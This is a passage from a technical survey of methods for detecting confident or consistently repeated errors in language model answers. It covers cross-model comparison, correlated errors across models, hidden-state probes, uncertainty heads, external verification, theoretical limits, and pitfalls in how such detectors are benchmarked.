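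Suppose that answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same and 0 otherwise:

| Answers | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats one answer, and the group gives it too | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model repeats one answer, and the group gives others | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The model and the group all split evenly between two answers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The comparison can distinguish the first two rows, which resampling cannot. But if every model makes the same mistake, TU is 0, just as it is when they are all correct.

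Hamidieh and colleagues tested the score on ten tasks with five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew two answers from each model and compared the result with ten answers from a single model. Averaged over the models, the AUROC rose on every task, with the largest gains on HotpotQA (0.15), conversational questions about a text (0.14) and German-to-English translation (0.13). On SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, where the models were most consistent, EU was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, so it provides information about confident errors.

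The effect on retained error was smaller. When the models answered 80% of the questions, filtering by TU instead of AU reduced the average retained error from 33.8% to 30.8% on HotpotQA and from 31.0% to 29.8% on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the error rose from 25.0% to 27.0%. The researchers attribute the weaker results there to questions with several valid answers, which make models disagree even when they are right. Shared misconceptions could also be responsible, because models that repeat the same myth don't disagree.

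The choice of models therefore matters. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that using models from different companies worked best of the many approaches the team tried. This avoids a group of near-copies, but the models may still make the same mistakes.

### How often do models share their errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this question, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on the first set, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the second set, which had more options, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company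 agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

Later studies of specific tasks found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but this is weak evidence that the models collectively know the law, because 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time if each question had four options.

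*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent models. They studied models used as judges, which decide which of two responses is better. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the equivalent number is

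$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Five small open models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten counted as $10/2.85 \approx 3.5$ independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

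Mixing strong and weak models reduces the overlap in their errors. The error correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A weak model's errors may be independent simply because it makes so many random ones.

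These figures seem to contradict the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, but they measure different things. The 60% and 87% count only questions on which both models are wrong. A cross-check also catches an error when the second model is right, so the share it misses is

$$P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

If a second model is also wrong on 30% of the first model's errors, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 18% of the first model's errors go undetected when their answers are compared. Models are more likely to give the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions because there are few wrong answers to choose from.

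In a less favourable case, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. GPT-4.1 gets about half of such questions wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4.1 on ten of the 46, so it repeated roughly 40% of GPT-4.1's errors. Both models usually gave these shared wrong answers very consistently. All four models were marked wrong on six questions, though the answer key may be at fault on at least one.

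The overlap in wrong answers varies greatly between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, and the rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which uses agreement between models to select answers, also identifies independent errors as the condition that decides whether this works. An operator therefore has to measure the overlap on labelled questions, and cannot infer it from the models having been trained by different companies.

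### Probes of the hidden state

A probe looks for signs of error in the values that a model computes while it writes or reads an answer. Training one takes four steps:

1. Collect questions with answers and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Run the model on each question and answer, and record its hidden state $h$, usually at the last token of one layer.
3. Choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$ is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones.
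4. Use $p$ as the score for new answers.

Unlike measures of confidence, a probe is trained on labels. If a model assigns equal confidence to a myth and a fact but represents them differently, the probe can learn the difference. The probe needs access to the model's internal values but no resampling.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes for 11 models on TruthfulQA and tested them on questions that were not in the training set. The AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. For four of the models, they compared the probe with P(True), the model's own estimate that an answer is true, and with semantic entropy:

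| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

A very simple rule works almost as well. It averages the hidden states of the right answers to get a point $\mu_R$ and those of the wrong answers to get $\mu_W$, after reducing the states to between two and eight dimensions. The score of a new answer depends only on which point is closer:

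$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{-\lVert h - \mu_R \rVert}}{e^{-\lVert h - \mu_R \rVert} + e^{-\lVert h - \mu_W \rVert}}$$

Distances of 3 and 4 give a score of $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. For GPT-2, 25 labelled answers were enough to reach 90% of the AUROC obtained with the full data.

The direction a probe finds also affects what the model writes. Adding it to Qwen2 7B's hidden state during generation lowered the error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect.

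However, the models read right and wrong answers that came with the dataset, so these probes were not detecting the models' own errors. The test may also be unfair to semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about a question and so cannot rank a right answer above a wrong one to the same question, as TruthfulQA requires.

The study by Tan and colleagues is closer to real use, because its probes scored answers that the models had written. On self-consistent errors, the probes' AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86 without a verifier, and between 0.69 and 0.79 when the probes were trained on the other dataset. Both ranges are below what most of the models reached on TruthfulQA.

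Probes largely lose their advantage over simpler measures on ordinary questions. For Qwen2 7B on three other datasets, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 and the distance rule had 0.91 to 0.97. Probes seem most useful for questions about misconceptions, where a model's confidence is most misleading.

The main weakness of probes is that they transfer badly to new subjects. Cho and colleagues tested probes trained on TruthfulQA on three other datasets, and the average AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.66. On a fourth, HaluEval, the probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they ranked false answers above true ones more often than not. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the information was present, but that probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the TruthfulQA probe's.

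Training the probe on several datasets at once raised its average score on unfamiliar datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-trained models, which had at least a billion parameters. It hardly helped for the three GPT-2 models. An operator therefore needs labelled errors from varied subjects, and should test the probe on a subject not included in its training data.

### Uncertainty heads

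Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, addressed the transfer problem by using different inputs. Their uncertainty head is a small transformer that scores each claim in a longer text. For every token, it receives each of the language model's attention heads' weights on the preceding few tokens, and the highest token probabilities. The language model stays unchanged.

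The training data came from biographies that the model wrote of fairly well-known people. GPT-4o split the texts into single claims and labelled each one supported, unsupported or impossible to judge. Labelling the answers to 3,300 prompts cost about $100.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding false claims, for Mistral 7B. The heads and competing methods were trained only on biographies.

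| Subject | Random score | Best other method | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The head outperformed the other methods on all eight subjects tested except landmarks. Adding other subjects to the training data changed the results by at most 0.02, so the head had learned something fairly general. According to MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), heads trained only in English also outperformed other methods in German, Chinese and Russian. The absolute scores on unfamiliar subjects are still modest, and many flagged claims would be true.

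Shelmanov explains that a detector trained on hidden states tends to memorise which topics the model handles well. The researchers' own comparison supports this. On biographies held back for validation, a detector using attention and probabilities scored 0.642, one using only hidden states scored 0.582, and one using all three scored 0.589. Adding hidden states to attention and probabilities made the detector worse, which is a typical sign of overfitting.

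Masking attention heads added little on closed-book questions, but these biographies also came from the model's memory. The pattern of attention may therefore contain evidence that masking misses, though token probabilities and labelled training also contributed to the result.

A head trained on GPT-4o's labels could miss errors that GPT-4o shares with the model that wrote the biography. If both models have learned the same myth, GPT-4o labels the claim as supported, and the head is trained to rate it as reliable.

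Other methods don't need labels. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) selects attention heads whose behaviour tends to change when a model makes things up, and combines their values with token probabilities. The method adds less than 1% to the response time.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Confidence*, combine ordinary output uncertainty with a measure of how stable the answer is over repeated random passes through the model. They report consistent gains on three sets of questions, especially on false answers designed to be hard to detect. Like resampling, however, this measure cannot flag an answer that never changes.

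### Checking against outside facts

All the methods so far infer an error from how models behave. Another approach is to test the answer itself, regardless of the model's confidence. To find out whether 3691 is prime, a program can divide it by the 17 primes below 60. None divides it evenly, so 3691 is prime and GPT-3.5's "no" is wrong, however consistently the model repeats it.

*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) illustrates the difference between agreement and checking. Its experiment starts with 16 copies of an operational record, 14 of them wrong. In an ordinary update, a model sees three earlier reports and decides which value to record. Three of the initial reports picked at random include at least two wrong ones 97.5% of the time, so a model that followed the majority would nearly always preserve the error. In a verification step, a program corrects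 the error at once by reading the original source and recording its value, without asking the model to agree.

Each kind of outside check has its own limits:

- **Retrieval** finds documents about the question and compares the answer with them. It can fail when the documents repeat the error. A search for the first woman who refused to give up her bus seat may mostly return pages about Rosa Parks. The model can also misread a correct document, as Qwen3-4B did when it moved someone from the garden to the bedroom.
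- **Tools** such as calculators and databases give exact results, but only for the operation that the model requests. If a stable error on a financial question comes from using the wrong formula, a calculator will evaluate the wrong formula perfectly.
- **Formal checking** accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It catches a false deduction that many models find convincing, but it cannot tell whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. Most everyday questions also have no formal version.

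These checks are most useful where a reliable source exists and a mistake would do enough harm to justify the effort of consulting it. They help little with a question whose answer nobody has recorded or can calculate.

### When is automatic detection possible?

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied what a detector can learn from examples. In their model, $K$ is the set of all true statements and $G$ is the set of statements that a language model can produce. The detector has a list of candidates for $K$ that doesn't identify the correct one. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether any given statement is in $G$. After each step, it guesses whether $G$ contains anything false. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

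They proved that such a detector exists exactly when an algorithm could eventually identify $K$ from true statements alone. An algorithm that has identified $K$ can search all statements for one that is in $G$ but not in $K$. To prove the converse, they run the detector on each candidate for $K$ as if it were the language model's output. The detector eventually rejects candidates that contain a false statement, and the examples rule out those that lack a true one. The first candidate to pass both tests is $K$.

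Identification is impossible for many collections. Suppose the statements are whole numbers, and the true ones are either those from 1 to some limit or all of them. The language model produces every number. If the detector is shown only the numbers 1 to 10 for long enough, it must treat 10 as the limit and report that the model produces falsehoods. Then 11 appears, and the same happens with 11 as the limit. If this continues forever, every number is true, yet the detector has made this false report infinitely many times.

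The paper's example of an impossible case, the multiples of an unknown number, doesn't work. The smallest multiple is the unknown number itself, so the detector can identify the set by always guessing the smallest number it has seen.

Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable collection if the detector eventually receives every statement with a correct label of true or false. The detector only has to check whether the language model can produce any statement labelled false, because any falsehood the model can produce will eventually appear with that label.

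This supports using labelled errors in probes and uncertainty heads, but only in a general way. The theorem sets no limit on how many labels the detector needs, and it assumes that they are all correct. It also concerns whether a model ever produces a falsehood, whereas an operator wants to know whether a particular answer is false. The impossibility result is similarly narrow, because it covers detectors that learn only from true examples. A detector with access to a database or a calculation can check directly whether a particular statement is true, which the theorem's detector cannot do.

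## How should these detectors be tested, and what do independent comparisons show?

The researchers who propose a detector usually choose the questions, the competing methods and the settings for its first test. Some also tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, as Gao and colleagues did with SPUQ. Independent comparisons avoid some of these problems, but their results still depend on which answers are included, how answers are judged wrong, and how many answers each method may sample.

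### Testing among confident answers

An overall AUROC combines errors that are easy to detect with errors that are hard. If a share $h$ of the errors are confident, it is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = h\,A_{\text{confident}} + (1-h)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

Each $A$ is the AUROC for separating all correct answers from that group of errors. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 errors are confident. A detector that scores 0.95 on the other 80 and 0.50 on the confident ones has an overall AUROC of 0.86. A detector that scores 0.90 and 0.70 on the same two groups also has an overall AUROC of 0.86, but only the second detector helps with confident errors.

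Recomputing the AUROC on confident answers alone tests whether a detector can tell confident errors from correct answers. When Kalita and Singh did this for altered images, the share of copies that kept their label separated the two no better than guessing.

Confident errors are rare, so this test gives a noisy estimate. With only 20 of them, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.12. The result also depends on the confidence cut-off. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of French questions, counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. These made up 16.6% of all answers for Gemma-3-27B but only 2.8% for Qwen3-32B, although the two models were similarly accurate (79% and 81%). A fixed cut-off mostly reflects how well each model is calibrated, so it is fairer to test the same share of each model's answers, such as the most confident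 half.

The score used to select confident answers is at a disadvantage in the comparison, because all the selected answers score high on it. Semantic entropy had this problem in the test by Tan and colleagues, who selected errors on which all samples agreed. An operator most needs to know whether a new detector improves on the confidence score already in use, so tests should use that score to select the answers. They should also report coverage and retained error as well as AUROC.

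### How labels can favour a score

Computing an AUROC requires labelling each answer right or wrong. A simple way is to compare its wording with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris". All of the reference appears in the answer, but only one of the answer's nine words appears in the reference. The usual score combining these two fractions, which ranges from 0 to 1, is 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.3 would label this right answer as wrong.

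Labelling long right answers as wrong favours any detector that scores short answers higher. For example, if a test set has 600 right and 300 wrong answers, and a third of each group is long, a score that only ranks short answers above long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5. If all 200 long right answers are labelled wrong, the 400 answers still labelled right are all short, while 300 of the 500 labelled wrong are long. The AUROC rises to $(300 + 0.5 \times 200)/500 = 0.8$, although the score contains no information about correctness. A score based on the probability of the whole answer would benefit in the same way, because that probability falls with each additional token.

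Many researchers now have a language model grade the answers instead. A good judge marks the long answer about Paris as correct, but it may also accept a popular misconception. Suppose a model makes 50 confident errors, of which 25 are stable, and the judge accepts ten of the stable ones as correct. That leaves 40 recorded errors, 15 of them stable, so a stability filter seems to miss 37.5% of the errors when it actually misses half. Giving the judge the reference answer makes such grading mistakes less likely. Multiple-choice questions need no judge, though the order of the options can affect the answers.

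Answer length can also mislead when the labels are right. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores can distinguish unclear inputs from clear ones. Its main test set contains photographs taken by blind people and their questions about them. Gemma 4 12B refused to answer 71% of the time on poor photographs, compared with 3% on clear ones, and its refusals apparently differed in length from its ordinary answers. Answer length alone identified the poor photographs with an AUROC of 0.87, better than semantic entropy's 0.77. Once the researchers controlled for length, the best score based on resampling reached only 0.67. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it reached 0.51, about chance.

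Answer length beat semantic entropy in eight of 24 combinations of model and type of unclear input, so it makes a good baseline for any new detector. Its advantage depends on the prompt. Asking for short answers reduced refusals and removed that advantage for Gemma 4 12B on the poor photographs.

### Comparing methods at the same number of answers

A method that rewords a question ten times and samples five answers to each wording should be compared with 50 ordinary samples, because more samples alone generally improve detection. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that use only the text a model produces, with the same number of answers for each method. The models were Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini.

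Three of the four datasets, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, have open-ended questions. CoQA's questions come from conversations about a text. The models answered 500 questions from each of the three, and GPT-5.1 graded the answers against reference answers. Eleven of the methods compare several answers with one another. Nine of these received five answers to the original question. The other two, SPUQ and Inv-Entropy, received one answer to the original question and one to each of four rewordings.

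The table lists AUROCs for five of the eleven methods, averaged over the four models. SelfCheckGPT measures how strongly the resampled answers contradict the answer being tested.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.782 | 0.803 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| SPUQ | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Average similarity of resampled answers | 0.766 | 0.773 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
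| Semantic entropy | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.761 |
| Inv-Entropy | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.706 | 0.756 |

On average, SelfCheckGPT ranked first, SPUQ sixth and Inv-Entropy last, but all eleven methods were within 0.03 of each other. Individual results are also uncertain. For example, GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, which left only about 25 errors to detect.

SPUQ and Inv-Entropy were the best two of the eleven methods on TriviaQA but the worst two on CoQA. One possible reason is that questions in a conversation often refer to something said earlier, as in "Where did she go next?", and rewording them may lose that connection. A trivia question is complete by itself, and rewording it may bring out a different answer from the model's memory. Masking attention heads, by contrast, worked better on grounded questions than on TriviaQA.

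SPUQ differs from most of the other methods in both its inputs and how it compares answers. The closest match is the average similarity of resampled answers, which uses the same similarity measure. Compared with that method, SPUQ gained 0.038 on TriviaQA and 0.022 on HotpotQA but lost 0.029 on CoQA, an average gain of about 0.01. This is probably the best estimate here of what rewording contributes, though the two methods also compare different pairs of answers.

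The test puts Inv-Entropy at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the method normally uses 50 answers. It had the lowest average calibration error of the eleven methods, at 0.120, but this is weak evidence of how well it finds errors. Many of the methods' scores don't range from 0 to 1, so Wang and Zhang had to convert them first, and the calibration error partly measures how well the conversion worked.

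Wang and Zhang rate the compute needed for both methods as medium, the same as for most methods based on resampling. However, getting five answers takes slightly more compute with rewording, because a model also has to write the four new questions.

### Methods that compare possible answers

Some methods outside this group of eleven did better. The highest average AUROC, 0.826, belonged to SteerConf, which is also a kind of perturbation. It leaves the question alone and changes the instructions, urging the model to be more or less cautious, and each time asks for an answer and a confidence. If $\mu$ is the average confidence, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $a$ the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the score is

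$$C = \mu \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu} \cdot a$$

Suppose five versions of the instructions produce confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and four of the five answers agree. Then $\mu = 0.7$, $\sigma = 0.21$ and $a = 0.8$, so $C \approx 0.43$. The score is well below the average confidence because both the answers and the confidences varied. If the model had given the same wrong answer with 90% confidence every time, the score would be 0.9.

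Another successful method asks the model to list several possible answers, with probabilities that add up to one and an option for "none of the above". It had an AUROC of 0.825 when averaged over repeated samples. With a single response, its AUROC was 0.771, almost the same as SPUQ's with five answers. An operator with a limited budget might try this method before rewording inputs.

The fourth dataset was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Wang and Zhang did not use SPUQ or Inv-Entropy there, because those methods apply only to open-ended questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.692, while a method called T3 reached 0.858. T3 has the model write an argument for every option and then assign probabilities based on all the arguments. This is encouraging for errors that a model would repeat under resampling, since the model has to write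 an argument for the right answer even if it would never have generated that answer itself. However, T3 needs a list of options that includes the right one, and most real questions don't come with one.

### Does a perturbation raise uncertainty more than chance?

Resampling the same question gives slightly different uncertainty scores each time, so a higher score after a perturbation may be due to chance. To account for this, *VLM-UQBench* measures the share of inputs whose uncertainty rises after a perturbation. It then splits the answers to each unperturbed input into two halves and measures how often the second half has the higher uncertainty. The difference between the two shares is the effect of the perturbation.

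Ties keep the share of inputs whose uncertainty rises by chance below 50%. If a model gives the same answer in every sample for 60% of the inputs, both halves of the samples have zero uncertainty for those inputs. Uncertainty rises by chance for half of the remaining 40%, which is 20% of all inputs. A perturbation that raises uncertainty for 35% of inputs therefore has a clear effect, even though 35% is less than half.

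The perturbations in this test make the input less clear, so a good uncertainty score should rise. The researchers added noise to images or covered parts of them, introduced typos, and made questions vague. They tested three scores based on resampling with four main models.

| What the researchers changed | Settings in which uncertainty rose more than chance |
|---|---|
| Image | 117 of 168 (70%) |
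| Question | 61 of 120 (51%) |
| Relation between image and question | 16 of 40 (40%) |

GPT-4o wrote the changes in the last row, and nobody checked whether they made the questions ambiguous, so the figure may be low partly because some changes didn't make them ambiguous enough. Uncertainty rose for many more inputs when Wang and colleagues edited questions about computer-generated scenes so that several objects fitted the description. For two models, the share of inputs with increased uncertainty was 28 percentage points higher than after an edit that preserved the answer.

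Edits that preserved the answer left the share within two percentage points of chance. That is reassuring about false alarms, but it also means that these scores are not much higher on a single edited question than on the original. A method based on such edits therefore has to compare the answers to different versions of the question, as SPUQ does.

The researchers also tested VL-Uncertainty, the method that combines blurring with rewording and that had consistently beaten semantic entropy in its developers' tests. Here, semantic entropy with the same sampling procedure did at least as well in most cases:

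| Source of uncertainty | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: VL-Uncertainty | Semantic entropy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: VL-Uncertainty | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Question | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Both together | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

These AUROCs measure how well a method detects unclear inputs, while the original tests measured how well it detects wrong answers, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The AUROCs also have margins of error of 0.04 to 0.07. Still, VL-Uncertainty's original lead doesn't extend to every use. Blurring an already blurry photograph may change little.

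In a separate test on the computer-generated scenes, some right answers became wrong after a perturbation. The rise in uncertainty identified these cases with a median AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.69 for the uncertainty of the perturbed input alone. An operator who has the uncertainty scores from before and after a perturbation therefore can't assume that the difference between them is more informative than the second score alone.

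### How far does stability repeat confidence?

If answers change only when the model was already unsure, a stability test adds nothing to the confidence score. The French study shows how far this is true for small spelling changes. Yu and colleagues removed apostrophes, removed accents or introduced typing errors in 3,360 multiple-choice questions from seven tasks. In the heavier version of each change, removing apostrophes affected about 5% of words, and removing accents or adding typing errors affected about 10%. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

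The published rates of changed answers are enough to calculate how a stability filter would have performed with a single edited copy. The first two columns give the shares of right and wrong answers that stayed the same under the heavier changes. The third gives the smallest share of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 that could have stayed the same, assuming that every wrong answer that changed was in this high-confidence group. For the last column, the researchers sorted the right answers into four equal groups by margin, the difference in probability between the top two options. The column shows which groups the answers that became wrong came from.

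| Model | Right answers unchanged | Wrong answers unchanged | Confident errors unchanged (at least) | Newly wrong answers from the lowest-margin quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95% | 91% | 68% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | 90% | 72% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 89% | 24% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 92% | 83% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95% | 87% | 82% | 85% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97% | 87% | 84% | 87% |

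Right and wrong answers were almost equally stable. A filter based on whether an answer changed would have an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.55, using the formula for a test with two outcomes. Most confident errors stayed the same for every model except perhaps Qwen3-32B, which made too few confident errors to give a useful limit.

The last column supports the suspicion that instability gives the same information as low confidence, as it mostly did in image networks. But the column covers only answers that were right at first, so it shows only how often the test raises false alarms. It suggests that confident right answers rarely change under small edits. An operator therefore has good reason to check a confident answer that does change, but few confident errors will change under such edits.

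These edits are mild, and actually rewording the questions might separate right from wrong answers better. A temperature fitted on the unedited questions also removed most of Gemma-3-27B's calibration error on the heavily edited ones, reducing it from 16.6% to 3.1%.

### Predicting which answers will change

In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) used uncertainty on the original question to predict which answers a perturbation would change. They tested 12 vision-language models on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images and made two altered versions of each question. The first added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the right option, so the right answer stayed the same. The second replaced the right option with "None of the options is correct", which became the right answer.

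When the extra option was merely added, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points. These small drops hide many changes in individual answers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got about a quarter of its right answers wrong after the change, and the commercial model GPT-4.1-Mini about 29%, while other answers changed from wrong to right. The table shows how well uncertainty on the original question predicted which right answers would become wrong, again as AUROCs:

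| Original uncertainty | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: option added | Right option replaced | GPT-4.1-Mini: option added | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen letter | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The model's confidence from a single pass through the original question predicts a good part of what the first perturbation would reveal. The prediction is far from perfect, so the changes under perturbation also contain information that the confidence lacks. That information may or may not concern correctness. Finding out requires testing what the perturbation score adds to confidence when predicting correctness, as was done for ASMI.

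When the researchers replaced the right option, accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, but average uncertainty rarely rose. The models mostly chose one of the remaining wrong options and were about as confident as before. This shows that a model can remain confident when every specific option is wrong, but it isn't a fair test of stability, because the right answer has changed.

Fazla and colleagues also found that detection was often worst where the model was least accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 69% of the questions about magnetic resonance images correctly, and its errors were easiest to detect there. It was right about a third of the time on microscope images of tissue and on endoscopy images, where no detector had an AUROC clearly above 0.60. The detectors may not be at fault, because when a model guesses, nothing in its behaviour distinguishes lucky right answers from wrong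 ones.

Differences between types of image can also inflate an overall AUROC. Suppose a score gives every magnetic resonance image the same high confidence and every tissue image the same low one. It cannot separate right from wrong answers within either type. Yet if the test has equal numbers of both, and the model's accuracy is 69% on magnetic resonance images and 32% on tissue images, the score's overall AUROC would be 0.69. A hospital that uses the model only for tissue images would get no benefit from the score, so a detector's AUROC should be measured on the kind of question it will be used for.
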